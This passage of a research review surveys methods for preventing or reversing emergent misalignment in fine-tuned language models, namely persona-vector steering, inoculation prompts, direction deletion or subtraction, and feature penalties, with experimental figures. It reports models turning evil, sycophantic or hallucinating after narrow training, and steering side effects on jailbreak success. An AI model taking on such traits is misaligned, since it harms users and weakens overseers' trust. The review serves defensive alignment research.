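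Nadaf (2026) independently obtained a similar result with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a small group of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing those directions from the weight gradients left the rate of misaligned answers unchanged at about 27%, but removing them from the activations prevented misalignment.

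*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports the opposite for a small image classifier that picks up a trait from another network's outputs. The trait was substantially suppressed when the researchers removed the part of each update that would strengthen it. But they identified that part by calculating the trait's gradient from the classifier's current weights. A persona vector is a fixed estimate made before training, and a model can learn the trait in ways the vector misses.

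### What the loss reveals

A defence that absorbs the trait by supplying it should make the training answers easier to predict. Grant and colleagues measured the average loss per token on the "evil" data before training:

| Added to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| "Evil" vector, strength 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |
| "Evil" prompts | 3.358 |

The prompts made a typical token about 40% more likely, as absorption predicts. The "evil" vector made the answers harder to predict, so steering at this strength doesn't protect the model by reducing its errors. Making the answers harder to predict isn't enough to protect the model either, because the random vector did so by about as much and the model trained with it still became evil.

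The loss and the direction of the training pressure are linked by a short piece of calculus. Steering adds εv to the activation at every token, where ε is the strength. A small increase in ε therefore changes the loss at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ · v)

with one term for each token t. The right-hand side is the total gradient along the vector, with its sign reversed from the direction in which training pushes. While the model would predict the data better with more of the vector, the loss falls as ε grows, and training pushes the activations towards the trait. Once there is too much of the vector, the loss rises, and training pushes them away. In between, the loss is at its minimum, the slope is zero, and the total push along the vector is zero too.

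For the "evil" vector, the average cosine changed sign at a strength of about 0.56. Across 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt, the sign change was always within 0.41 of the strength with the lowest loss, and usually within 0.2. The match isn't exact because the cosine counts every token equally, while the slope of the loss depends more on tokens with large gradients. When "evil" prompts were also present, the loss reached its minimum at a lower strength, as expected if the prompts already supply some of the trait.

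Weak steering can therefore reduce the model's need to learn the trait, much as prompts do, while strong steering supplies too much of the trait, so training adjusts the weights to offset the excess. But the linear model of absorption doesn't fit the results exactly. If the vector represented the whole trait, a strength of 0.56 would leave nothing to learn, and anything stronger would make the model less evil than before. The fine-tuned model still scored 44.5 for evil at a strength of 1.5, which is further evidence that the vector captures only part of the trait.

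Inoculation prompts affect training differently from steering vectors. Grant and colleagues measured how the prompts shifted the average activation at each layer, then trained a model with those shifts added as vectors and no prompts. This protected the model better than the prompts did, with a score of 13.0 compared with 31.6. But the gradients had an average cosine of 0.428 with those produced by the prompts, lower than the 0.665 for ordinary undefended training. Adding the full shift at every layer may have compounded its effect, so a more careful imitation might come closer. Since removing the push along the "evil" direction didn't weaken inoculation either, nobody can yet fully explain how the prompts protect the model.

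### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more traits. They matched the strengths with a harmless second habit where they could and otherwise kept the main settings. The last column shows how much steering changed the average cosine with the trait's vector before training. Negative values mean a shift away from the trait.

| Trait | No defence | Steering | Inoculation | Shift from steering |
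|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 | −0.0336 |
| Sycophancy | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | −0.0220 |
| Hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | −0.0526 |
| Pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.0750 |
| Spanish | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | +0.0004 |
| Capital letters | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.0293 |
| Optimism | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 | −0.0393 |

Both methods almost eliminated the three style traits. Steering also lowered the model's optimism score below the 77.7 it had before training.

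Steering protected least against hallucination, which here means inventing facts, even though it produced the second-largest shift in the table at strength 9. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, hallucination also stayed at 70% or more in all three models. The vector may miss most of what makes a model invent facts. For Spanish, steering gave full protection with almost no shift, possibly because the Spanish vector affects the loss very unevenly and the chosen strength happened to fall where the average cosine passes through zero. At slightly lower and higher strengths, the shift was large and away from Spanish.

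The size of the shift didn't predict protection across models either. Training on the "evil" data without a defence produced scores between 90 and 93 in Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reduced these to 42.2, 62.5 and 55.8 respectively, so scores fell most in Qwen3-4B, but the shift was largest in Llama. In all three models, steering changed the direction of the push from towards evil to away from it, and random vectors of the same length didn't. Inoculation was about as effective as steering in Qwen2.5-14B, with a score of 64.1, and far more effective in the other two, with scores of 2.2 and 0.9.

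When asked to play an evil assistant, Qwen3-4B refused, and none of its 1,000 answers counted as evil. The usual method therefore produced a vector that separated refusals from normal answers, which served as an accidental control. Steering with it didn't protect the model. The researchers then computed a new vector by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers that Qwen2.5-14B had written, and steering with this vector did protect the model. A vector from the same model and questions can therefore still fail if it doesn't represent the trait.

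The gradient measurement was tested on new traits in the same model. For pirate speech, steering reversed the pressure measured before training and cut the score after training from 95.2 to 2.5, while a random vector left it at 89.2. For hallucination, the pressure already pointed away from the vector without steering, so there was nothing to reverse, and the score was 98.5 with steering and 99.2 without it. But the measurement doesn't reliably predict whether steering will work. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pressure along the sycophancy vector also pointed slightly away from the trait without steering, yet steering still protected the model.

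The evidence linking measured pressure to the final score is weaker among inoculation prompts. Across nine single prompts against sycophancy, the correlation was 0.65, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Sets of three to five prompts produced similar pressure but protected much less, with scores of 41 to 80 compared with an average of 5.6 for single prompts. Grant and colleagues suggest that a single prompt works better because it acts the same way at every training step.

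### Reducing a trait the model already has

Relieving the pressure to learn a trait can stop a model from acquiring it, but can't remove a trait the model already has. Removing it requires pressure in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues tested this by training the already evil model, which had scored 91.7, on the same data again. Compared with a second round of undefended training, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation lowered it by 0.7.

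The gradients help explain the difference. On a milder set of "evil" data, their push towards evil was 0.0141 in the original model but −0.0039 in a model already trained on that data. The trained model could predict the answers well, so there were few errors left for a prompt to remove, but a steering vector still forced the weights to compensate.

Even half the "evil" vector, which is too weak to reverse the pressure in a fresh model, removed 8.9 points from the evil model's score. At strength 9, steering removed 88.4 points. At every strength tested on both models, steering lowered the evil model's score by almost as much as it protected the fresh one, and the two amounts differed by at most 2.8 points. The final score depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on whether the model started out evil. The linear model also predicts this, because the weights settle where they offset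 the vector, regardless of their starting values.

Inoculation can reduce an existing trait when the model has learned it less thoroughly. One model's milder "evil" score of 34.3 fell to 30.3 after more undefended training, to an average of 25.5 with single inoculation prompts and to 2.1 with steering. In two models with less previous training on the trait, single prompts lowered the score by about 9 and 10 points more than undefended training did. These models still had something to learn from the data, so a prompt could reduce some of the training pressure towards the trait.

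Steering also reduced the other traits when the model already had them. For example, it lowered pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and capital letters from 97.8 to 25.1. The only exception was hallucination, which steering had also largely failed to prevent.

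## What happens when the direction is deleted or subtracted during training

Preventative steering adds a trait's vector during training, and the model then learns less of the trait. Researchers have also prevented emergent misalignment by deleting the misalignment direction during training. But subtracting the direction, which pushes the activations away from misalignment by a fixed amount, has made misalignment worse.

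The linear model of absorption predicts all three results. It also predicts that removing the direction from the gradient would be enough, without changing the activations, but experiments that did this have often had almost no effect on the trait.

### The direction in models that are already misaligned

Deleting a direction during training makes sense only if misaligned models use it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the model on bad medical advice using nine rank-1 adapters, after which 11.25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then computed a direction for each layer by subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned ones. When they deleted each layer's direction from that layer at test time, no misaligned answers remained.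 When they instead deleted layer 24's direction from every layer, 1% of answers were still misaligned.

Deleting the same direction also reduced misalignment in models it didn't come from. In a copy of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on reckless extreme-sports advice with 336 rank-32 adapters, deleting the medical model's direction cut the share of misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. Soligo and colleagues used deletion of a random vector as the baseline. They also added misalignment directions to the original chat model, and up to half of its answers became misaligned. The original model could therefore already turn activity along these directions into bad behaviour.

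Later studies give figures for similar controls. When Nadaf deleted a group of persona directions from a misaligned model at test time, misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while deleting random directions gave 28.2%. Drake and Eberstadt, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. Deleting that model's own misalignment direction from its most sensitive layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. Deleting a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't help, so these directions don't always transfer between models.

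There may also be several ways to produce the same misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues trained one model with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds one vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. That vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, although each could make the model misaligned. The changes they caused in later layers were more alike, with a similarity of up to 0.42. A method that blocks one direction could therefore miss a very different one that has a similar effect.

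### Deleting directions while the model trains

To delete directions during training, researchers build the operation into the model's computation. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular vectors of length one, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − QQᵀh

on every forward pass. Later layers receive nothing along the deleted directions. The gradient travels back through the same operation, so it loses its component along those directions too.

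In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced deleting directions during training as a way to control what models learn. They first fine-tune a model and find the main directions in which its activations changed. Then they read texts that score high or low on each direction, pick out the directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts, such as violence or illegal activity, and train a fresh copy of the model with those directions deleted. The deletion isn't needed at test time.

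Researchers deleted selected directions from two models as the models learned to write insecure code. They report that this reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and that both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left much more misalignment for the same amount of insecure code. Deleting directions that researchers had chosen by reading examples also worked better than deleting random directions or the largest ones. This suggests that the deletion didn't work just by slowing down learning.

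Nadaf found the directions without first training a misaligned model, by running the same answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because only the prompts differed, differences between the activations reflected how the writer was described. Nadaf took up to four directions from these differences at each of three middle layers, and deleted them while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice.

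After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned. After training with the persona directions deleted, none were, even though Nadaf switched the deletion off before the test. Deleting the same number of random directions at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%. The result also held for reckless sports advice, and a second pass through the financial data brought back almost no misalignment.

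The random control matched the number of directions, the layers and the operation, but not how much of the activation the deletion removed. Four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions contain on average 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.08%. The persona directions contained much more. The experiment therefore can't distinguish directions that represent bad character from other directions that the model uses heavily. Nadaf also drew only one random set and reused it in all three training runs, so the agreement between runs is little evidence of how other random sets would behave.

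The deletion also seems to have removed the narrow habit the model was trained on. On questions about finance, the share of answers in the reckless style of the training data fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf used the same alignment score to measure both the narrow habit and the broad misalignment, so a general rise in alignment would lower both. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character of any kind, or the reckless adviser may be part of the broader trait. The persona directions overlap considerably with the direction for the default assistant (average cosine 0.565), but removing this overlap before deletion didn't change the result.

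A narrower deletion had a smaller but more selective effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a LoRA adapter while deleting a single misalignment direction from five late layers. Like the others, they stopped deleting the direction before testing. Over three training runs, an average of 1.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% after ordinary training and 5.0% when they deleted a random direction instead. In the run where they compared code security, 8.0% of the model's usable code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random deletion, so the model mostly kept its habit of writing insecure code.

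### Blocking selected features

A penalty can discourage the model from strengthening a trait without deleting anything. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They kept 20 features and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

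penalty = λ × average of [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that misaligning training had strengthened, the second covers those it had weakened, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature in the first group has an activation of 2 in the original model, raising it to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while lowering it to 1.5 adds nothing. The model can keep using the feature as it did before, which deletion would not allow.

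Training on bad financial advice without the penalty made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A penalty 100 times stronger reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

Penalising the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when models were trained on other harmful data. Across six domains, including health advice and insecure code, strong penalties reduced misalignment by 90% to 95% relative to ordinary training. At a setting that reduced it by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the bad advice or insecure code that the model was meant to learn became only about 4% less common. Broad misalignment can therefore fall sharply while most of the narrow habit remains, which makes it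 less likely that the loss of the narrow habit in Nadaf's work was unavoidable.

The penalty reduced the unwanted behaviour less, and in some cases barely or not at all, when it targeted random features or features selected only because training had changed them most. It was also less effective when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled which features it should keep from rising and which from falling.

With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It returned even when the later layers were frozen, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's as each word was generated removed the misalignment again. A new search at that layer then found other features that could control the behaviour, and penalising these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower.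 The misalignment had most likely returned through directions in that layer that the first 20 features didn't cover.

### Subtracting the direction

Deleting a direction sets the component along it to zero, whatever its value, while subtracting the direction shifts that component by a fixed amount, which the model can still offset during training. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction from three middle layers during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and stopped subtracting it before they tested the models. They repeated the experiment three times with each of two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

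| Model | No steering | Misalignment direction subtracted | Random direction of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The figures are averages, except for the range in the last column. Subtraction increased misalignment in all six training runs, and the random vector never raised it above the level without steering. A larger subtraction didn't always cause more misalignment, though. In the one 32B run that included a weaker setting, halving the strength raised the share of misaligned answers from 31.3% to 33.5%.

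Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction. Training still pushes the model to reproduce the bad advice, and the subtraction makes this harder, so the weights change to produce more activity along the direction than they otherwise would. The extra activity remains once the subtraction stops. The linear model predicts this effect, which is the reverse of preventative steering.

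The explanation is still an interpretation of the change in behaviour. If it is right, activations should extend further along the misalignment direction in models trained with subtraction than in models trained ordinarily. Comparing the two sets of models with the steering switched off would test this directly.

In the 32B model, the random vector reduced misalignment from 19.2% to 12.0% on average, which the linear model doesn't predict. A vector this strong apparently interferes with learning in general. The misalignment direction raised misalignment to 28.4% despite any such interference, so its specific effect may be closer to the difference from 12.0% than from 19.2%. By contrast, the random vector that Grant and colleagues used gave almost no protection. How much a random vector protects probably depends on its strength and on how the model is trained.

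Drake and Eberstadt also added the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.5%, the same as without steering. They conclude that pushing the activations along a direction during training isn't enough to install the trait. Under the linear model, adding the direction should never install it. The rate was already so close to zero that the experiment couldn't have revealed a fall.

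### When training relies on the direction

The same study found that deleting a misalignment direction helps in one setting, while subtracting one does harm in another. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the direction's role in training. They argue that a small adapter trained on insecure code uses the direction as a shortcut, since a generally malicious character makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Deleting the direction forces the model to learn the coding task another way. In full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the direction is part of a larger solution spread across many weights, and training restores whatever the researchers subtract.

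The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning supports the idea of a shortcut. Over four runs with the 32B chat model, LoRA training on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data and about 0.1% for LoRA training on secure code. A fifth run gave a similar contrast, but one of the five LoRA runs produced almost no misalignment. After training on insecure code, the weight changes lay along the misalignment direction about 3.7 times as much as chance would predict with LoRA, and 1.4 times as much with full fine-tuning.

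Adapters with more capacity also seemed to rely less on the shortcut. At the main learning rate, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The pattern held at a higher learning rate but reversed at a lower one, where the rank-1 adapter did not learn to write code at all. The effect of rank therefore depends on how far training has gone.

On the answers used to define the misalignment direction, LoRA moved the chat model's activations towards misalignment and full fine-tuning moved them away. On a separate set of ordinary answers, both methods moved them away, with cosines of −0.04 for the rank-32 LoRA adapter and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had the lower cosine on both sets, but whether LoRA moved the activations towards misalignment depended on the text, which makes the activation results harder to interpret.

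To test whether the direction helps with the task, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed as they moved the original model's activations along it. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code, so a small step towards misalignment made the training answers easier to predict. The slope was close to zero for a random direction. But it was −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope for insecure code was almost zero.

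The slope stayed much larger in models that had been fully fine-tuned on bad advice. Its size was 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine. The share of misaligned answers rose in the same order, from 6.4% to 13.9% to 21.7%, and insecure code was lowest on both measures. This fits the idea that training on bad advice continues to rely on the direction, though four data sets would have the same order on both measures by chance one time in 24.

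The type of data can't explain the whole contrast between deletion and subtraction. Nadaf deleted persona directions and prevented misalignment from openly harmful financial and sports advice, so deletion can also work when the harm in the data isn't hidden. Drake and Eberstadt's two experiments also differed in the operation, the training method and the layers. The operation may matter most, because a model can make up for a fixed subtraction by producing a larger component along the direction, but deletion removes the extra as well. To find out, researchers would have to run both operations on the same data with the same training method.

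### Why removing the gradient may not be enough

Grant and colleagues removed the part of the activation gradients that lies along the direction, and Nadaf did the same with the weight gradients. In both cases, the models learned almost as much of the trait as before. This suggests that deletion does not work just by stopping the gradient along the direction.

Nadaf's comparison is imperfect because the deletion experiment trained adapters on seven kinds of weight matrix, while the gradient experiment trained them on only the two kinds that write to the residual stream. However, each experiment had its own control. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions, misaligned answers fell from 26.7% to 11.5%. Updates along those directions can therefore teach the model some of the trait, but the model can also learn it without them.

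In a discussion of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues described testing the two effects of their method separately. In one version, they deleted the directions from the activations but computed the gradient as if the directions were still there. In the other, they changed only the gradient. For one of their two models, deleting from the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method, and changing only the gradient did not work. For the other model, deleting from the activations alone had no effect on misalignment, while changing only the gradient recovered most of the full method's benefit.

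The second model shows that removing the gradient can work, possibly because of the choice of directions. Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from a model that had already completed the harmful training, so they knew where its activations would move. Grant and colleagues, and Nadaf, built theirs before training, so these may miss part of what training changes.

For the first model, deletion may have acted as preventative steering. A participant in the discussion pointed out that zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. Suppose a well-behaved model's activations usually have a component of −3 along the misalignment direction. Deleting the direction raises the component to 0, which has the same average effect as adding 3 units of misalignment. If the usual component is +3, deletion has the same average effect as subtracting 3 units.

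Casademunt and colleagues then trained both models with fixed vectors based on the average component that deletion removes. The vector that protected against misalignment pointed the same way as the shift from deletion in the first model, but the opposite way in the second. They had to make the vectors three to five times as long to get close to the full effect. The results suggest that deletion pushed the first model towards misalignment and the second away from it, although nobody in the discussion had checked this by measuring the models' behaviour without training. In the second model, blocking the gradient must have outweighed the push in the wrong direction.

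It is unclear which way deletion pushed Nadaf's model. Before training, Nadaf checked that the model's activations had a large enough component along the persona directions for deletion to matter, but this check ignored the component's sign.

Another possible explanation is that training can change how strongly the model responds to a direction as well as how much activity there is along it. Casademunt and colleagues raise this possibility for the model in which changing only the gradient failed. The following toy model extends their suggestion to the other results. It is an inference, and none of these studies tested it. Suppose that

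trait = r × h

where h is the activity along the direction and r is how strongly later layers respond to it. At the start h is 1 and r is 0.2, so the trait is 0.2. The training data show it at level 1, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − rh)²

The gradient for r is −(1 − rh)h, and the gradient for h is −(1 − rh)r, so training can strengthen the trait by increasing either r or h.

| Change during training | What training does | Trait once the change is removed |
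|---|---|---|
| None | Raises r and h until rh = 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for h removed | Leaves h at 1 and raises r to 1 | 1 |
| Direction deleted | Changes neither, because later layers receive nothing to respond to | 0.2 |
| 4 units added | Changes neither, because 0.2 × (1 + 4) is already 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 unit subtracted | Raises r and h until r(h − 1) = 1 | About 2 |

When the gradient for h is removed, the model learns the whole trait by responding more strongly to existing activity. Deletion prevents this because it removes the signal r needs to learn. Subtraction only weakens that signal, so the model learns too much.

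This could apply to Nadaf's gradient experiment even though the matrices that read from the stream were frozen, because the filter would not have caught two kinds of change. Later layers could still have learned to write something different when activity along the persona directions switched their neurons on. Earlier layers could have changed the stream in other directions, and the frozen parts of the network could then have converted those changes into activity along the persona directions.

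The toy model has only one direction, so deleting it always works. In a real network, training can switch to a direction that researchers haven't covered, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. Deletion should therefore protect a model only if it covers most of the directions that could carry the trait, or if it happens to push the model towards the trait, as preventative steering does.

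Replacing the component along each direction with its usual average, instead of zero, would help distinguish these possibilities. This would still keep the model from learning through the direction, but it would no longer shift the activations on average. If the protection disappeared, accidental steering would be the likely explanation. If it remained, and removing only the gradient still failed, the model would probably have been learning to respond more strongly to a direction it already had.

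## How specific is the effect? Side effects and unrelated training

An intervention can depend on the right direction and still change more than researchers intended. To check how specific it is, they target one trait and measure the effect on other behaviours. They can also train a model on something unrelated and check whether the trait declines anyway.

If suppression is targeted, other traits should change only as far as their directions overlap with the target's, and unrelated training should have little effect on the target trait. If suppression is non-specific, recently learned behaviours should weaken together, and almost any further training should reduce the target trait. The intervention could also act on something broader than the trait it is meant to target, such as a malicious character that underlies several traits. Those traits would then weaken together, while an unrelated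 habit such as writing in capital letters would remain.

### When slower learning looks selective

Models often learn the narrow task in their training data before they pick up broad side effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but that stopping at step 8 preserved their task performance and alignment. A method that only slows learning could therefore look like a targeted defence.

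Suppose, with invented numbers, that after t steps a model has learned the following shares of the task and of the broad trait:

task = 1 − exp(−t/4)

trait = 1 − exp(−t/40)

After 40 steps, the model has learned almost all of the task and 63% of the trait. An intervention that makes all learning five times slower leaves it where it would have been at step 8, with 86% of the task and 18% of the trait. The intervention has removed most of the trait and little of the task, even though it slows the learning of both equally. A fair test compares the model with an undefended one that has learned the task equally well. Casademunt and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their deletion method did better than training on fewer examples.

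### Side effects of preventative steering

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, tested whether steering against one trait also changes how readily a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data showing either hallucination or sycophancy, adding the matching persona vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded. Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% on the trait they had been taught.

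| Trait in the data and vector | Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
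| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination lowered attack success by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it lowered hallucination. Most of this drop had occurred by a steering strength of 1.25, when every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so a developer who measured only general knowledge and hallucination would have missed the drop in attack success.

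Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often, but compliance with the unsafe requests in another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success didn't change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, a sizeable increase that made the model less safe.

The hallucination result is harder to interpret because training on invented facts seems to have weakened refusal. Without steering, attacks succeeded against Llama 61% of the time after training on hallucination but only 8% after training on sycophancy. The vector may have prevented much of this weakening, possibly because it contrasts answers that invent facts with answers that don't, many of which presumably admit ignorance. It may therefore partly represent a readiness to answer anything. If the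 vector supplied this readiness during training, the weights would have needed to change less to produce it, as the linear model of absorption predicts.

The audit can't confirm this explanation because it has no random-vector control, no HarmBench scores for the models before fine-tuning, and only one run per setting. Percentage points may also exaggerate the contrast, since hallucination scores started near the top of their scale, where a large change in the underlying tendency can produce a small change in the score.

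Steering a trained model towards one trait can also change others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applied an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B to a copy of the model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial data. Two versions of the method cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively. Honesty therefore exceeded the original model's 56.3%, while more than half of the misalignment remained, which suggests that honesty and alignment overlap but are not the same.

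### Repair by training on something else

In February 2026, Gulati and Raval compared unrelated training with steering as ways to repair a model (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*). They trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on ordinary questions about other images rose from 1.37 to 70.71 out of 100. The score is the average across questions, counting only the worst of three answers to each.

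Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different domain cut the score to 40.79. For steering, Gulati and Raval subtracted the average difference between the misaligned and original models' activations. The best steering result was 50.36, at layer 20 and a strength of 1.7. At a strength of 1.1, steering at layer 20 or 25 gave about 55. Raising the strength to 1.7 at layer 25 increased the score to 69.09, probably because it made the answers less coherent.

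Training worked better than this steering method, although neither came close to a full repair. But the harmless examples were safe answers from BeaverTails-V, a safety data set, so they could have taught safe behaviour directly even though their subject was different. The steering vector also captured the average effect of fine-tuning, including changes unrelated to misalignment.

Repair can be much more complete in text models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They misaligned models with data from one cell and then trained them on good answers from each cell in turn. Misalignment had spread most strongly to prompts that shared the training task, but good answers from most cells could bring it close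 to zero, whichever task had caused it. Wang and colleagues likewise used correct answers from a different field to repair a model trained on insecure code.

These results show that the repair data need not match the harm, but they don't show how much of the repair depends on what the data contain. Epifano (2026) tested this more carefully in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of their answers to general questions were misaligned. Each copy then received 107 more training steps on one of three data sets, which had the same number of examples and similar answer lengths.

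| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | About 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60.2 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Corrections of the original bad advice | 2.4% | 75.0 |

Training on ordinary chat produced about half of the reduction, and training on correct medical advice produced the rest. Reusing the questions from the bad-advice data added almost nothing to alignment.

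Ordinary chat shows a helpful assistant at work, though, so it isn't a neutral treatment. Training on it also greatly improved the medical answers without teaching medicine, which fits the view that it strengthens the assistant's character, which then competes with the unwanted behaviour. In a separate experiment, Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad advice with answers about subjects such as bicycles and home improvement before training. When people had written the replacement answers, 26.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 26.8% when the deleted advice wasn't replaced. When a language model had answered the same questions, the figure was 21.8%. Telling that language model to be especially careful and avoid harm made no meaningful difference. The style of a competent assistant may therefore matter more than explicit safety content, though the effect of the human answers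 remains uncertain with three runs per condition.

Answer length can also distort such comparisons. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

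A repaired model may also score well only on the standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4o, trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, still gave some misaligned answers under a coding prompt.

### Keeping the model close to its original behaviour

Developers can also use a small set of good examples while the model is learning from the harmful data. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. They wanted Qwen3-8B to learn to give bad medical advice, a stand-in for a useful but risky skill, while staying aligned on everything else. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

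Simply mixing these examples into the training data didn't improve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gave a better trade-off. For two sets of probabilities p and q over possible next tokens y, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

It is zero if the probabilities match. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. The training loss becomes

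L = task loss + λ × average divergence from the original model on the good examples

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour but makes it harder for the model to learn the task. The penalty and a version of DPO gave the best results of the seven methods, but neither eliminated the trade-off.

One reader questioned why the penalty should beat simple mixing by so much. If p comes from the original model, the average loss on answers generated by that model equals D(p‖q) plus a constant, so training on those answers should push the model in the same direction as the penalty. The advantage might come partly from where the good examples came from, or from comparing all the token probabilities instead of learning from one chosen token at a time.

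The penalty contains neither a vector for misalignment nor a description of it, but it can protect general alignment while the model learns a narrow task. A selective outcome therefore does not prove that a method acts along a trait's direction.

Azarbal and colleagues also tested these methods on sycophancy. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which users either asked for a solution or proposed one, which was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. Their good examples were conversations in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. Removing the part of each task update that lay along the gradient for these examples gave the best balance, and the KL penalty was also promising, but the results varied widely between runs.

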